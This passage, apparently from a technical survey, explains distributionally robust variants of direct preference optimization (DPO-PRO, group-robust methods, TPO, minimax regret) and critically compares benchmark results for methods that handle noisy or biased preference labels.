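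*Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) describes the combination as worst-case training with the filter as an "optimistic" layer on top. In these terms, Dr. DPO has only an optimistic layer and KLDPO only a pessimistic one. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) proposes two checks for any method meant to handle both outliers and population shift. The method should reduce to outlier-resistant training when the population does not change, and to standard DRO when the data contain no outliers. KLDPO fails the first check because removing the shift leaves plain DPO. Dr. DPO fails the second because no positive $\beta'$ turns it into worst-case training.

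Even a method that passes both checks needs a rule for which high-loss labels to discard, and the reason a label is unusual cannot be inferred from its loss. DORO assumes that the labels with the highest losses are errors and those with the next highest are underrepresented cases. Content-aware noise can break that assumption. In the earlier example of a strong length bias, the few labels that contradicted the model, and so would have the highest losses, were all correct. DORO would drop them first and Dr. DPO would nearly ignore them, whereas KLDPO would give them most of the weight.

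## Robustness to wrong label probabilities and to the worst source

KLDPO and similar methods guard against changes in the prompts, answers and labels at once. A developer who knows where the data are weak can use a narrower ambiguity set that covers only the label probabilities, as in DPO-PRO, or only the mix of sources, as in group-robust methods.

### DPO-PRO and uncertain label probabilities

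Kim, Verma and colleagues introduced DPO-PRO (DPO with Preference Robustness) in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*. They argue that developers control how prompts and answers are generated, so uncertainty about both shrinks as the dataset grows. Uncertainty about the labels remains, because AI judges keep making the same errors and people are subjective and change their minds. A method that guards against improbable prompts as well as label errors becomes too cautious about the data it has.

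The argument holds for systematic errors because, as the length example showed, more labels make a biased share more precise but do not remove the bias. It is weaker for random inconsistency, which averages out over repeated labels on the same pair. More prompts from the same pool do not help if future users ask different questions, and DPO-PRO does not account for this shift.

Let $q$ be the recorded probability that people prefer the first answer to the second, known as a soft label, and let $p$ be the true probability. DPO-PRO allows any $p$ within a chi-squared distance $\rho$ of $q$:

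$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}\le\rho.$$

If $m$ is the margin in favour of the first answer, the expected loss is $p\,L(m)+(1-p)\,L(-m)$, where $L(m)=-\log\sigma(m)$ as before. This is a straight line in $p$, so the worst case lies at the end of the interval that conflicts most with the model:

$$\hat p=\begin{cases}\max\big\{0,\;q-\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\big\} & \text{if } m>0,\\[2pt] \min\big\{1,\;q+\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\big\} & \text{if } m\le 0.\end{cases}$$

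For a soft label of 0.7 and $\rho=0.1$, the interval is $0.7\pm0.145$, or 0.555 to 0.845. If the model's margin is 2, the two possible losses are $L(2)=0.127$ and $L(-2)=2.127$. The worst case is $\hat p=0.555$, which gives a loss of $0.555\times0.127+0.445\times2.127=1.02$, compared with 0.73 at the recorded 0.7. If the margin is −2, the worst case is 0.845, and the loss rises from 1.53 to 1.82.

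Both increases are 0.29, which is 0.145 times the size of the margin. This follows from the identity $L(-m)=L(m)+m$. As long as $\hat p$ stays between 0 and 1, the DPO-PRO loss is the ordinary soft-label loss plus a penalty:

$$q\,L(m)+(1-q)\,L(-m)+\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\;|m|.$$

The penalty per unit of margin is highest for soft labels near one half and disappears at 0 and 1. Kim and colleagues describe it as penalising confidence when the preference is ambiguous. The penalty needs no inner search, so a training step takes almost the same compute as in DPO.

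For the pair above, the ordinary soft-label loss is lowest at $\sigma(m)=0.7$, a margin of 0.85, while the DPO-PRO loss is lowest at $\sigma(m)=0.555$, a margin of 0.22. If the interval around a soft label includes one half, the DPO-PRO loss is lowest at a margin of zero. At $\rho=0.1$, this applies to every soft label between 0.35 and 0.65, so DPO-PRO treats those pairs as ties. It also shrinks margins when the true probability is further from one half than the recorded one, which happens when labels are flipped at random.

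### What soft labels measure

Most datasets record only which answer won. Kim and colleagues suggest several ways to get a soft label: averaging the votes of several annotators, asking an AI judge the same question repeatedly, asking it for a numerical score, reading the probabilities it assigns to the two verdicts, or converting a reward model's scores with the Bradley–Terry formula.

With a single vote, $q$ is 0 or 1, the interval has no width and DPO-PRO reduces to DPO. The same often happens with a few votes. If people prefer an answer 70% of the time, three annotators will all agree in 37% of cases, and those pairs get no correction. Kim and colleagues suggest replacing 1 with $1-\varepsilon$ if a developer wants protection with single votes, but then every pair has the same penalty per unit of margin.

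A bias in the soft labels is a bigger problem, because a soft label measures a judge's consistency, which can differ greatly from its accuracy. Suppose an AI judge biased towards length gives the longer answer a probability of 0.95, when only 30% of people prefer it. At $\rho=0.1$ the interval runs from 0.88 to 1, and $\rho$ would have to be about 9 to include the true value. The interval is narrowest where the judge is most confident, whether or not the judge is right. Asking the same judge ten times would only reproduce the 0.95. Averaging several judges helps only to the extent that their errors differ, and Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to about two independent ones.

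### How DPO-PRO performed

Kim and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini, a small language model, on UltraFeedback. They treated the probabilities from a reward model as the true $q^*$ and trained on noisy soft labels, $(1-\varepsilon)\,q^*+\varepsilon\,(1-q^*)$. The table gives win rates against the dataset's chosen answers, as judged by the same reward model and by GPT-4o-mini.

| Method | Reward model: ε = 0 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.6 | GPT-4o-mini: ε = 0 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.6 |
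|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8 | 28.2 | 21.8 | 43.8 | 36.2 | 27.0 |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4 | 29.1 | 21.4 | 44.9 | 38.8 | 25.5 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6 | 27.8 | 22.0 | 43.2 | 35.2 | 28.8 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 31.3 | 27.7 | 23.2 | 41.7 | 33.3 | 29.0 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2 | 27.0 | 24.1 | 40.3 | 33.5 | 28.0 |

Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO beat the other methods at every noise level on the reward model's measures, but their figures show DPO and Dr. DPO ahead at $\varepsilon=0.3$, the most realistic of the three settings. GPT-4o-mini also preferred both of them to DPO-PRO at $\varepsilon=0$ and $\varepsilon=0.3$.

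DPO-PRO's clearest lead is at $\varepsilon=0.6$, where the noise reverses the ranking of every pair and squeezes all the soft labels into the range from 0.4 to 0.6. With $\rho=0.1$, DPO-PRO treats that whole range as ties, so its loss is lowest when the model stays at its starting point. It probably did best because it learned almost nothing from the reversed labels. The test also suits DPO-PRO in general, because the noise makes each soft label less confident, whereas a real labelling error can come with a soft label of 0.99.

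The comparison with Dr. DPO is also uncertain, because the formula Kim and colleagues print for it gives more weight to pairs with high losses, as KLDPO does, whereas the actual Dr. DPO gives them less.

In a second experiment, Llama 3 8B wrote scoring rules to decide which mothers in an Indian health programme should get phone calls from health workers. An AI judge compared each pair of rules ten times to produce the soft labels. Between no noise and $\varepsilon=0.3$, DPO's win rate fell from 55% to 45%, while DPO-PRO's rose from 35% to 64%. Noisier labels should not nearly double a method's win rate, so these results may vary widely from run to run.

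### From pairs to rankings

*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, July 2026) extends the idea of uncertain labels to datasets that rank several answers to each prompt. It uses the Plackett–Luce model, in which the labeller picks the best of all $K$ answers, then the best of those that remain, and so on. At each stage, the probability of picking an answer is proportional to $e^{g}$, where $g=\beta s_\theta(y)$ is the answer's implicit reward. With two answers, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

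The ambiguity set lets a share $\rho$ of the probability move from the recorded ranking to any other ranking. Writing $\ell(\tau)$ for the loss on ranking $\tau$ and $\tau^*$ for the recorded ranking, the robust loss is

$$(1-\rho)\,\ell(\tau^*)+\rho\,\max_\tau\,\ell(\tau).$$

Wu, Qian and colleagues prove that the worst ranking always orders the answers from the model's lowest-scoring to its highest-scoring. Sorting the scores is therefore enough to find it, which avoids searching, for example, the 3.6 million possible rankings of ten answers.

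Suppose three answers have implicit rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the recorded ranking puts them in that order. The loss is 0.72 for the recorded ranking and 3.72 for the reverse ranking. At $\rho=0.05$, the robust loss is $0.95\times0.72+0.05\times3.72=0.87$.

With two answers, the formula simplifies to $L(m)+\rho\max(0,m)$, which is conservative DPO when the model's ranking matches the label and plain DPO when it doesn't. The method limits overconfidence by stopping margins from growing past $\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$. However, it doesn't discount suspect labels, since a label that strongly contradicts the model's ranking keeps its full gradient weight, which is 0.98 at $m=-4$.

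Wu, Qian and colleagues tested it on UltraFeedback, which has four answers per prompt. They corrupted some or all of the training rankings by moving a lower-ranked answer to first place. The table shows Kendall's τ on clean test rankings, where 1 means the same order, 0 means chance-level agreement and −1 means the reverse order.

| Model and share of rankings corrupted | DPO | KLDPO | Ranking loss, ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.10 |
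|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, none | 0.298 | 0.277 | 0.288 | 0.276 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 40% | 0.244 | 0.263 | 0.243 | 0.251 | 0.236 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, all | 0.036 | 0.031 | 0.119 | 0.154 | 0.116 |
| Qwen3-8B, none | 0.316 | 0.331 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| Qwen3-8B, 40% | 0.302 | 0.296 | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| Qwen3-8B, all | 0.039 | −0.016 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

When every top rank was wrong, $\rho=0.05$ improved on the plain ranking loss by about 0.04 with both models, which means two more pairs in every hundred were in the right order. Switching from DPO to a ranking loss helped more, by 0.06 to 0.08, presumably because the order of the other answers was still informative. The radius needs careful tuning, since $\rho=0.10$ did worse than no robustness in every corrupted setting in the table.

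The pattern was similar under a milder corruption that swapped the two neighbouring answers with the closest scores. With 40% of rankings corrupted this way, setting $\rho=0.05$ improved on the plain ranking loss by 0.006 to 0.008.

The method also helped when the model generated its own answers during training and a reward model ranked them. With Qwen3-8B and four answers per prompt, the reward model ranked the trained model's answer above the starting model's on 66% of prompts without robustness and 72% with $\rho=0.05$. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer to the dataset's chosen answer on 24% of prompts without robustness and 29% with $\rho=0.05$. But $\rho=0.02$ gave almost no gain on either measure.

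### Group Robust Preference Optimization

Besides uncertainty about labels, another reason to distrust an average is that a dataset may combine labels from people who want different things. When two groups give opposite labels for the same pair, the loss terms partly cancel, and DPO favours the majority's preferences. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) reports that DPO did poorly on a test set of minority preferences for this reason.

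Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, train for the group that the model currently serves worst. (Their abbreviation, GRPO, also stands for an unrelated reinforcement learning algorithm.) If $\mathcal{L}_g$ is the average DPO loss on the labels from group $g$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\,\max_g\,\mathcal{L}_g(\theta)\;=\;\min_\theta\,\max_{w}\,\sum_g w_g\,\mathcal{L}_g(\theta),$$

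where the weights $w_g$ are non-negative and sum to one. The ambiguity set contains every possible mix of the groups, and leaves the labels within each group unchanged. Training alternates between the weights and the model:

1. Draw a group $g$ in proportion to its share of the data, and draw a pair from it.
2. Multiply $w_g$ by $e^{a\,\ell N/N_g}$, where $\ell$ is the loss on the pair, $a$ is a step size, $N$ is the size of the dataset and $N_g$ is the size of the group. Then rescale the weights to sum to one.
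3. Update the model on the pair, with its gradient multiplied by $w_g N/N_g$.

The factor $N/N_g$ makes up for drawing small groups less often. The weights depend on accumulated losses, so a steady gap in loss between groups has a growing effect on them. If two groups start with equal weights and have constant losses of 0.4 and 0.7, then with $a=0.1$ the second group will have about 95% of the weight after 100 steps.

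For log-linear policies, Ramesh and colleagues prove that averaging the parameters over $T$ steps gives a worst-group loss within order $1/\sqrt{T}$ of the lowest possible. The loss is convex for these policies, and *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) proves that with convex losses, worst-group training (group DRO) is equivalent to ordinary training with some fixed set of group weights. The alternating updates are a way to find those weights.

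Ramesh and colleagues also add the group's name to each prompt, so the model can answer groups differently instead of compromising between them. This requires knowing which group each user belongs to.

### Tests on simulated groups and national opinions

Ramesh and colleagues first simulated two groups with different rewards and 300 labelled comparisons. They compared their method, which uses adaptive weights, with ordinary training and with fixed weights that correct for group size. When the groups differed only in size, fixed weights did nearly as well as adaptive ones. When one group's preferences were also harder to learn, adaptive weights gave a clearly lower worst-group loss. The same held for groups of equal size, where fixed weights have no effect.

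To test the method on real opinions, they used survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 questions per country. They trained Gemma-2B with the squared loss of IPO, labelling each country's most popular answer as better than a randomly chosen alternative. Over five runs, the group-robust version had a lower loss and higher accuracy than ordinary IPO for the worst-served country. Training raised the weights of two countries on which the model had done badly before preference training.

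The labels in this experiment are unusually clean, because each is the most popular choice in a whole national sample. The result shows that the method can reduce gaps between groups with different views, but not how it behaves when one group's labels contain more errors. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the method helps little when groups are balanced and equally hard to learn. They also warn that worst-group training can lower average performance, and suggest mixing the two objectives, with weight $\chi$ on the worst group and $1-\chi$ on the average. They leave the choice of $\chi$ to future work.

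### TPO

Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, published in October 2026, combine protection against three kinds of shift, each with its own radius:

- **Groups:** the weights can move a limited distance from each group's share of the training data. With two equal groups and a radius of 0.1, neither can get more than 60% of the weight.
- **Prompts:** the numerical representation of each prompt can move a small distance in the direction that raises the loss.
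- **Labels:** up to a share $\rho$ of the probability can move to the opposite label. This gives the same loss as the ranking method with two answers, $L(m)+\rho\max(0,m)$.

Each training step searches for the most harmful change to each prompt, raises the weights of the groups with the highest resulting losses, then updates the model. Jian and Yang prove that the estimated parameters approach the best robust ones at a rate of about $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the size of the smallest group, so a single small group limits the guarantee for all groups.

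They tested TPO on a dataset of emotional texts, changing the mix of groups, replacing words in the prompts with synonyms, changing the reward that determined the labels, or doing all three. The table gives the percentage of test pairs that Qwen2.5-0.5B ranked correctly.

| Method | Group shift: average | Worst group | All three shifts: average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8 | 76.2 | 82.6 | 76.4 |
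| WDPO | 82.7 | 78.9 | 84.2 | 78.8 |
| TPO, groups only | 83.0 | 76.8 | 82.1 | 76.1 |
| TPO, prompts only | 82.8 | 80.4 | 84.4 | 79.7 |
| TPO, labels only | 82.8 | 78.0 | 83.2 | 76.1 |
| TPO, all three parts | 84.6 | 81.7 | 85.3 | 79.9 |

The full method did best. Used alone, the group weights raised worst-group accuracy by less than one point under a group shift, while the prompt changes raised it by more than four. The six groups were clusters of similar texts found by an algorithm, so the experiment tests changes in subject matter rather than disagreement between annotators.

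Jian and Yang also reversed some of the training labels. Robust DPO did best when the labels to reverse were chosen at random, as expected from its theory. When an attacker reversed the clearest preferences, Dr. DPO did well at low reversal rates and TPO did best at higher ones. On general benchmarks, TPO's most consistent gain was in instruction following, where the best setting raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 75.4% to 79.6%. TPO's scores on the other five benchmarks were within about 1.5 points of DPO's.

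### When one source is noisier

Worst-group training assumes that a high loss means a group needs more attention. A high loss can also mean that the group's labels contain more errors. Suppose everyone agrees which answer in each pair is better, and two sources of equal size record that preference with flip rates of 5% and 35%. The lowest average loss that any model can reach on a source with flip rate $\varepsilon$ is

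$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log(1-\varepsilon)-\varepsilon\log\varepsilon,$$

which is 0.20 for the first source and 0.65 for the second. (These are in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.)

If the prompt names the source, the model can fit both sources perfectly, but the gap of 0.45 remains. With a step size of 0.1, the noisier source would have 99% of the weight after 100 steps, so almost all further training would go to the source with the least informative labels.

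The result is worse if one policy has to fit both sources. At any positive margin $m$, the sources' losses are $L(m)+0.05m$ and $L(m)+0.35m$, so the noisier source is always the worst group and the reliable source has no influence. The objective is lowest at a margin of 0.62, which is what DPO would learn from the noisier source alone. Plain DPO on the pooled labels would reach a margin of 1.39, even though it ignores who gave each label.

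Limiting the weights reduces the damage. Giving half of the objective to the average loss raises the margin to 0.97, and TPO's 60% limit on the noisier source's weight raises it to 1.21. Both still give more weight to the source with more errors.

### Subtracting what each group can achieve

A more direct remedy is to compare each group with its own best possible result. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, proposed minimising the largest regret, or excess loss:

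$$\min_\theta\,\max_g\,\big[\mathcal{L}_g(\theta)-\mathcal{L}_g^*\big],$$

where $\mathcal{L}_g^*$ is the lowest loss that the model class can reach on group $g$. When both sources in the example are fitted perfectly, both have an excess loss of zero and neither gains weight. With a single policy, the two excess losses balance at a margin of 1.50, slightly above plain DPO's 1.39.

The same correction appears in other fields. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) uses it to combine patient groups whose records contain different medical tests. It lists noisier outcomes as one reason the lowest achievable loss can differ between groups. *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) draws a similar contrast with group DRO, which does not remove the lowest achievable loss. For preference data, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*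 describes Chidambaram and colleagues' MinMax-DPO, which minimises the largest regret across subgroups.

The difficulty is finding $\mathcal{L}_g^*$. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) trains a separate model for each group alongside the main one, which takes a lot of compute with language models. These models must also be evaluated on held-out labels, because a large network that memorises its training labels would put $\mathcal{L}_g^*$ near zero for every group, and subtracting it would have almost no effect. Once a good model exists, though, estimating $\mathcal{L}_g^*$ takes few labels. For the source with a 35% flip rate, 100 held-out labels would give a standard error of about 0.03, which is small compared with the gap of 0.45.

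If a developer knows each source's flip rate, robust DPO's unbiased loss also makes the groups comparable, because both sources in the example then have the same expected loss for the same policy. With the exact likelihood, the lowest expected losses for the two sources still differ, at 0.20 and 0.65. Robust DPO still has its weakness with memorised labels.

Subtracting the achievable loss keeps groups from getting more weight because their labels are noisy. But the method still fits the model to every group's recorded preferences, and it cannot identify a source whose labels are consistently wrong.

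### Mistaken or underserved

Suppose three sources of equal size compare detailed answers with concise ones. Two of them choose the detailed answer 90% of the time and the third chooses it 30% of the time. A single policy that does not know the source would learn these margins in favour of detail:

| Approach | Margin for the detailed answer |
|---|---|
| Reliability estimated from agreement | grows without limit |
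| Plain DPO | 0.85 |
| Smallest worst excess loss | 0.48 |
| Smallest worst-group loss | 0 |

Crowd-BT would give the third source a reliability of 0.3 and reverse its votes, as in the earlier example of an annotator who prefers concise answers. Worst-group training instead gives the third source enough weight to cancel the other two, so the model favours neither answer.

When a source disagrees with the others, reliability weighting treats it as mistaken, while group robustness treats it as underserved. It is impossible to tell from the labels alone which is right, because careless annotators and people who like concise answers can produce exactly the same votes. If the third source is careless, worst-group training discards a clear preference, but if it represents people who want shorter answers, reliability weighting counts their votes as evidence against what they prefer. Adding the source's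 name to the prompt avoids the compromise, but the model will then also reproduce a careless source's errors whenever a prompt includes its name.

A developer therefore needs evidence from outside the votes, such as expert checks or repeated questions. Different kinds of feedback may also help. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) notes that recorded disagreement may come from lasting differences between people, annotators who had no preference but had to choose, or both. Letting annotators record ties would separate some of these cases. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) likewise links hidden differences between groups to a need for richer feedback than pairwise choices.

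Neither approach corrects a bias that every source shares. Ferrara and colleagues note that reweighting groups addresses only differences between annotators. If all three sources overvalued length, no mix of them would favour shorter answers, and their agreement would make all three look reliable.

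## How the methods compare in tests

The inventors of a method usually choose the data, settings and judge for its tests, so win rates from different papers are hard to compare. Two studies from the second half of 2026 each trained several methods under the same conditions. Cho and colleagues ran the broader one in August to test PLC-DPO. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* reused much of that setup in October to test RW-DPO. Each study introduced one of the methods it compared, so neither is neutral.

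### PLC-DPO's benchmark

Cho and colleagues trained three models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B) on four preference datasets and tested them on up to seven sets of prompts, which gave 57 combinations of dataset, model and test. A reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, compared each method's answers with those of plain DPO trained on the same data. A win rate of 50% therefore means "as good as DPO". Each method kept the same settings throughout. (γ-PO, one of the baselines, gives each pair its own target margin.)

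| Method | UltraFeedback | HH-Golden | Nectar | ORPO-mix | All 57 | Worst of 57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 60.7 | 74.3 | 50.6 | 50.2 | 60.5 | 41.2 |
| rDPO | 45.4 | 78.9 | 49.2 | 48.1 | 55.5 | 36.9 |
| Dr. DPO | 50.2 | 52.7 | 48.5 | 49.2 | 50.3 | 37.6 |
| γ-PO | 49.6 | 51.2 | 48.7 | 48.9 | 49.7 | 42.5 |
| RE-PO | 48.0 | 50.4 | 49.9 | 48.8 | 49.2 | 36.5 |
| ROPO | 59.6 | 39.0 | 34.6 | 48.9 | 46.7 | 12.7 |

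PLC-DPO had the best average, but its lead depended heavily on the dataset. On Nectar and ORPO-mix, which Cho and colleagues consider comparatively clean, no method clearly beat DPO. On UltraFeedback, ROPO nearly matched PLC-DPO and was slightly ahead with Llama-3-8B. rDPO came second only because of its results on HH-Golden, and without that dataset its average would be 47%. The overall average gives UltraFeedback three times the weight of ORPO-mix. If all four datasets were weighted equally, PLC-DPO's lead over rDPO would shrink from 5 points to about 3.5.

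It is unclear which method the rDPO row represents, because Cho and colleagues' list of baselines cites, for rDPO, the paper by Park and colleagues that introduced R-DPO, the length penalty.

Random variation between training runs was large. Cho and colleagues trained DPO, ROPO and PLC-DPO on UltraFeedback with three random seeds each and compared every model with the first DPO run. On Vicuna's 80 prompts, DPO averaged 41% against that run. The first run scores 50% against itself, so the other two must have averaged about 37%. Changing only the seed therefore moved DPO's result by about 13 points. Results varied less on the larger test sets. PLC-DPO averaged 59% on AlpacaEval 2 and 55% on UltraFeedback's test prompts, and ROPO averaged 58% and 56%. Both methods beat DPO fairly reliably, but these results don't show which of the two is better.

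The win rates also depended on the judge. For the Qwen2.5-7B answers to the Vicuna prompts, PLC-DPO's win rate was 61% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge and 77% when the reward model was. ROPO's win rates were 55% and 72%, respectively. On 200 AlpacaEval 2 prompts judged by Claude, both methods had a win rate of about 57%.

Cho and colleagues also flipped 5% to 30% of the UltraFeedback labels at random and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B for one epoch. The next table gives win rates on Vicuna against DPO trained on the unflipped labels.

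| Method | 5% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 66.9 | 65.6 | 71.3 | 61.9 |
| ROPO | 55.6 | 55.0 | 65.0 | 56.9 |
| RE-PO | 46.9 | 48.1 | 40.6 | 38.8 |
| Dr. DPO | 51.3 | 46.3 | 43.1 | 33.8 |
| γ-PO | 51.9 | 48.8 | 43.8 | 31.3 |
| rDPO | 49.4 | 46.9 | 35.0 | 26.9 |

PLC-DPO and ROPO scored above DPO at every flip rate, while the other four methods fell below it at 10%. With 80 prompts, each figure has a standard error of up to 5.6 points, so the improvement in PLC-DPO's and ROPO's scores at 20% is probably due to chance.

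Results on Nectar and ORPO-mix were similar. With Qwen2.5-7B and no added flips, PLC-DPO performed about as well as DPO on both datasets. With 30% of labels flipped, PLC-DPO beat DPO trained on the same flipped labels 72% of the time on Nectar and 70% on ORPO-mix, while ROPO beat it 69% of the time on both. PLC-DPO's win rate rose partly because the added flips made DPO worse.

### RW-DPO's language-model test

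The RW-DPO test trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs, with 0% to 30% of the labels flipped at random. Each method ran for two epochs with each of three random seeds. Skywork-Reward-V2 then compared the models' answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a model trained with DPO on unflipped labels for the same time. Conservative DPO (cDPO) and rDPO were given the true rate of added flips, and PLC-DPO used its published settings.

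| Method | No added flips | 10% flipped | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| cDPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

In this test, rDPO recovered most of the performance DPO lost when 10% of the labels were flipped, but only about a third of it when 30% were flipped. PLC-DPO and RW-DPO lost no performance at any flip rate, and the differences between them are within the variation between random seeds.

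PLC-DPO and RW-DPO showed resistance to flips only in the second epoch. After one epoch, measured against the same two-epoch DPO models, PLC-DPO fell from 48.5% with no added flips to 32.6% with 30% added flips, RW-DPO fell from 48.8% to 31.6%, and DPO fell from 37.8% to 26.4%. The two methods' lead over DPO shrank from about 11 points to 5 or 6. After the second epoch, their lead grew with the flip rate, from 3 or 4 points to about 20.

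This may explain why PLC-DPO resisted flips after only one epoch in Cho and colleagues' own test. They trained on all of UltraFeedback, about three times as many pairs as in the RW-DPO test, so one epoch involved more training than two epochs in that test.

### Why both methods win without added flips

Methods designed to correct wrong labels can beat DPO on UltraFeedback even when nobody has added errors, possibly because the dataset already contains some. Skywork-Reward-V2 ranked the responses in the opposite order to the label in 22.9% of held-out pairs, and PLC-DPO tended to give those pairs a higher flip share. Removing PLC-DPO's ability to reverse labels cut its average win rate over DPO on four tests from 59% to 52%. PLC-DPO also had no advantage on the cleaner Nectar and ORPO-mix datasets until flips were added.

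But Skywork-Reward-V2 was also the judge. If a method moves away from labels that conflict with this reward model's scores, its win rate will rise whether or not those labels were wrong.

The other explanation is that the methods improve training in general, for example by regularising it (keeping the model from fitting the data too closely). Results on HH-Golden support this, because PLC-DPO beat plain DPO there 74% of the time even though the dataset seems to contain few errors to correct. The FA-DPO tests suggest it has few errors because plain DPO ranked nearly all of its test pairs as labelled.

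The RW-DPO test also measured how much of each method's correction went to flipped pairs. For PLC-DPO, this share equalled the flip rate at 10%, 20% and 30% flips, exactly what chance would give. However, the test recomputed these corrections from the final model because PLC-DPO does not store them during training. Cho and colleagues tracked them during training with 20% flips and found an average flip share of 0.47 for flipped pairs and 0.20 for the others. Both measurements could be right if the correction favoured flipped pairs at first but stopped doing so as the model fitted the wrong labels.

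RW-DPO's correction was better targeted, with 26% to 51% of it falling on flipped pairs, but this still seems too little to explain its results. At a 30% flip rate, it flagged 30% of the flipped pairs and 13% of the others. Dropping every flagged pair would leave 26% of the remaining labels flipped. Judging by its scores at flip rates of 20% and 30%, plain DPO would have a win rate of about 38% on that dataset, far below RW-DPO's 55%. RW-DPO also only reduced the flagged pairs' weights instead of dropping them. Either the wrong labels it flagged do much more harm than other wrong labels, or most of the gain comes from something else.

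Accuracy on held-out pairs with their original labels points to another source. After training with 30% flips, DPO ranked 65% of these pairs correctly, while PLC-DPO and RW-DPO each ranked 61%. A model that had recovered the original preferences should have done better than DPO. (cDPO had the highest accuracy, 67%, and the lowest win rate.)

The general effect is less clear. On the original Anthropic-HH data, Cho and colleagues found that every method eventually made the model worse, because many of the chosen answers were poorer than those the model could already write. PLC-DPO declined much later, which is consistent with regularisation. In the RW-DPO test, by contrast, both methods seemed to speed up training. With no added flips, they did almost as well after one epoch as DPO did after two. Reducing the influence of pairs that contradict the model lets the remaining pairs move it faster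 in the direction it is already going. That direction could be towards better answers, or towards something else the judge favours, such as length. Training DPO for longer, then comparing answers of equal length, would help to distinguish these possibilities.

The general effect probably explains most of the lead that appears when no flips are added, at least in the RW-DPO test. Correcting some real errors may also contribute.

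### Why the baselines change places

Older methods rank differently from paper to paper. The table gives win rates in per cent, which can be compared only within a row. The first row comes from Afzali and colleagues' tests of CNRPO, the second from the RW-DPO test, and the last two from Cao and colleagues' tests of RE-PO.

| Training data and model | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of labels biased towards length, Llama-2-7B | 36.2 | 33.5 | 57.0 |
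| 20% random flips, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.7 | 36.6 | 46.6 |
| No added errors, Mistral-7B | 28.5 | 29.7 | 28.1 |
| No added errors, Llama-3-8B | 40.8 | 41.3 | 37.3 |

In the first two rows rDPO is best and cDPO worst, and in the last two the order is reversed.

The judges' treatment of length explains at most part of this. Afzali and colleagues used win rates that were not adjusted for length, and rDPO wrote the longest answers. Cao and colleagues adjusted theirs for length, but on Llama-3-8B, rDPO's unadjusted win rate trailed DPO's by even more, at 35.4% to 42.9%.

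Knowing the flip rate may matter more. In the RW-DPO test, rDPO had the exact rate of added flips, but nobody knows the rate in the data that Cao and colleagues used. Even the "true" rate in a flipping experiment leaves out errors already in the labels. If 10% of the original labels were wrong, flipping 20% of all labels at random would make 26% of them wrong.

The amount of training could also change how the methods rank. In the RW-DPO test, DPO, cDPO and rDPO were within about a point of one another after one epoch and separated only in the second. rDPO keeps increasing margins while cDPO limits them, so too little training should favour rDPO over DPO, and DPO over cDPO. Too much training should reverse that order. DPO was still improving in the second epoch at every flip rate, so rDPO's lead in that test may partly reflect too little training. Afzali and colleagues trained for three epochs,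 but did not test whether DPO needed more.

Tuning affects all of these comparisons. Mahadik (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, found that DPO's performance depends strongly on the learning rate and $\beta$, and that developers need to tune both for each model, dataset and goal. The tests by Cho and colleagues and the RW-DPO test instead used one learning rate and one $\beta$ (0.01) for nearly every method. This keeps the comparison simple but favours methods that suit those values. Mahadik also found that the settings with the lowest validation loss often do not do best on benchmarks. RW-DPO's threshold was chosen by validation loss, but this made little difference because the three candidate values gave win rates within 0.1 points of each other.

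The ranking of newer methods also varies between studies. In Cao and colleagues' tests on Mistral-7B, RE-PO improved DPO's win rate by seven points. In Cho and colleagues' benchmark, Mistral-7B trained with RE-PO on UltraFeedback won only 49% of comparisons with DPO. The two studies used different versions of the model and different answers to the UltraFeedback prompts. Cao and colleagues also found that RE-PO's gain was sensitive to the initial reliability value.

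### Checks by other groups

A competing group partly replicated the PLC-DPO result in its test of RW-DPO. Both studies compared PLC-DPO with DPO on UltraFeedback's 2,000 test prompts, using Qwen2.5-1.5B and no added flips. Cho and colleagues reported a win rate of 52.5% and the competing group reported 53.8%, so both found a small gain. But the replication used the same code and judge, so it would have repeated any fault in either.

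Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared 20 versions of DPO without proposing a new one. Li trained Qwen2.5-1.5B five times with each version, using pairs of answers to school mathematics problems, and measured accuracy on new problems. DPO scored 49.8%, cDPO 50.7%, and a version Li classes as distributionally robust 50.9%. No version was significantly better than DPO after correction for the number of comparisons.

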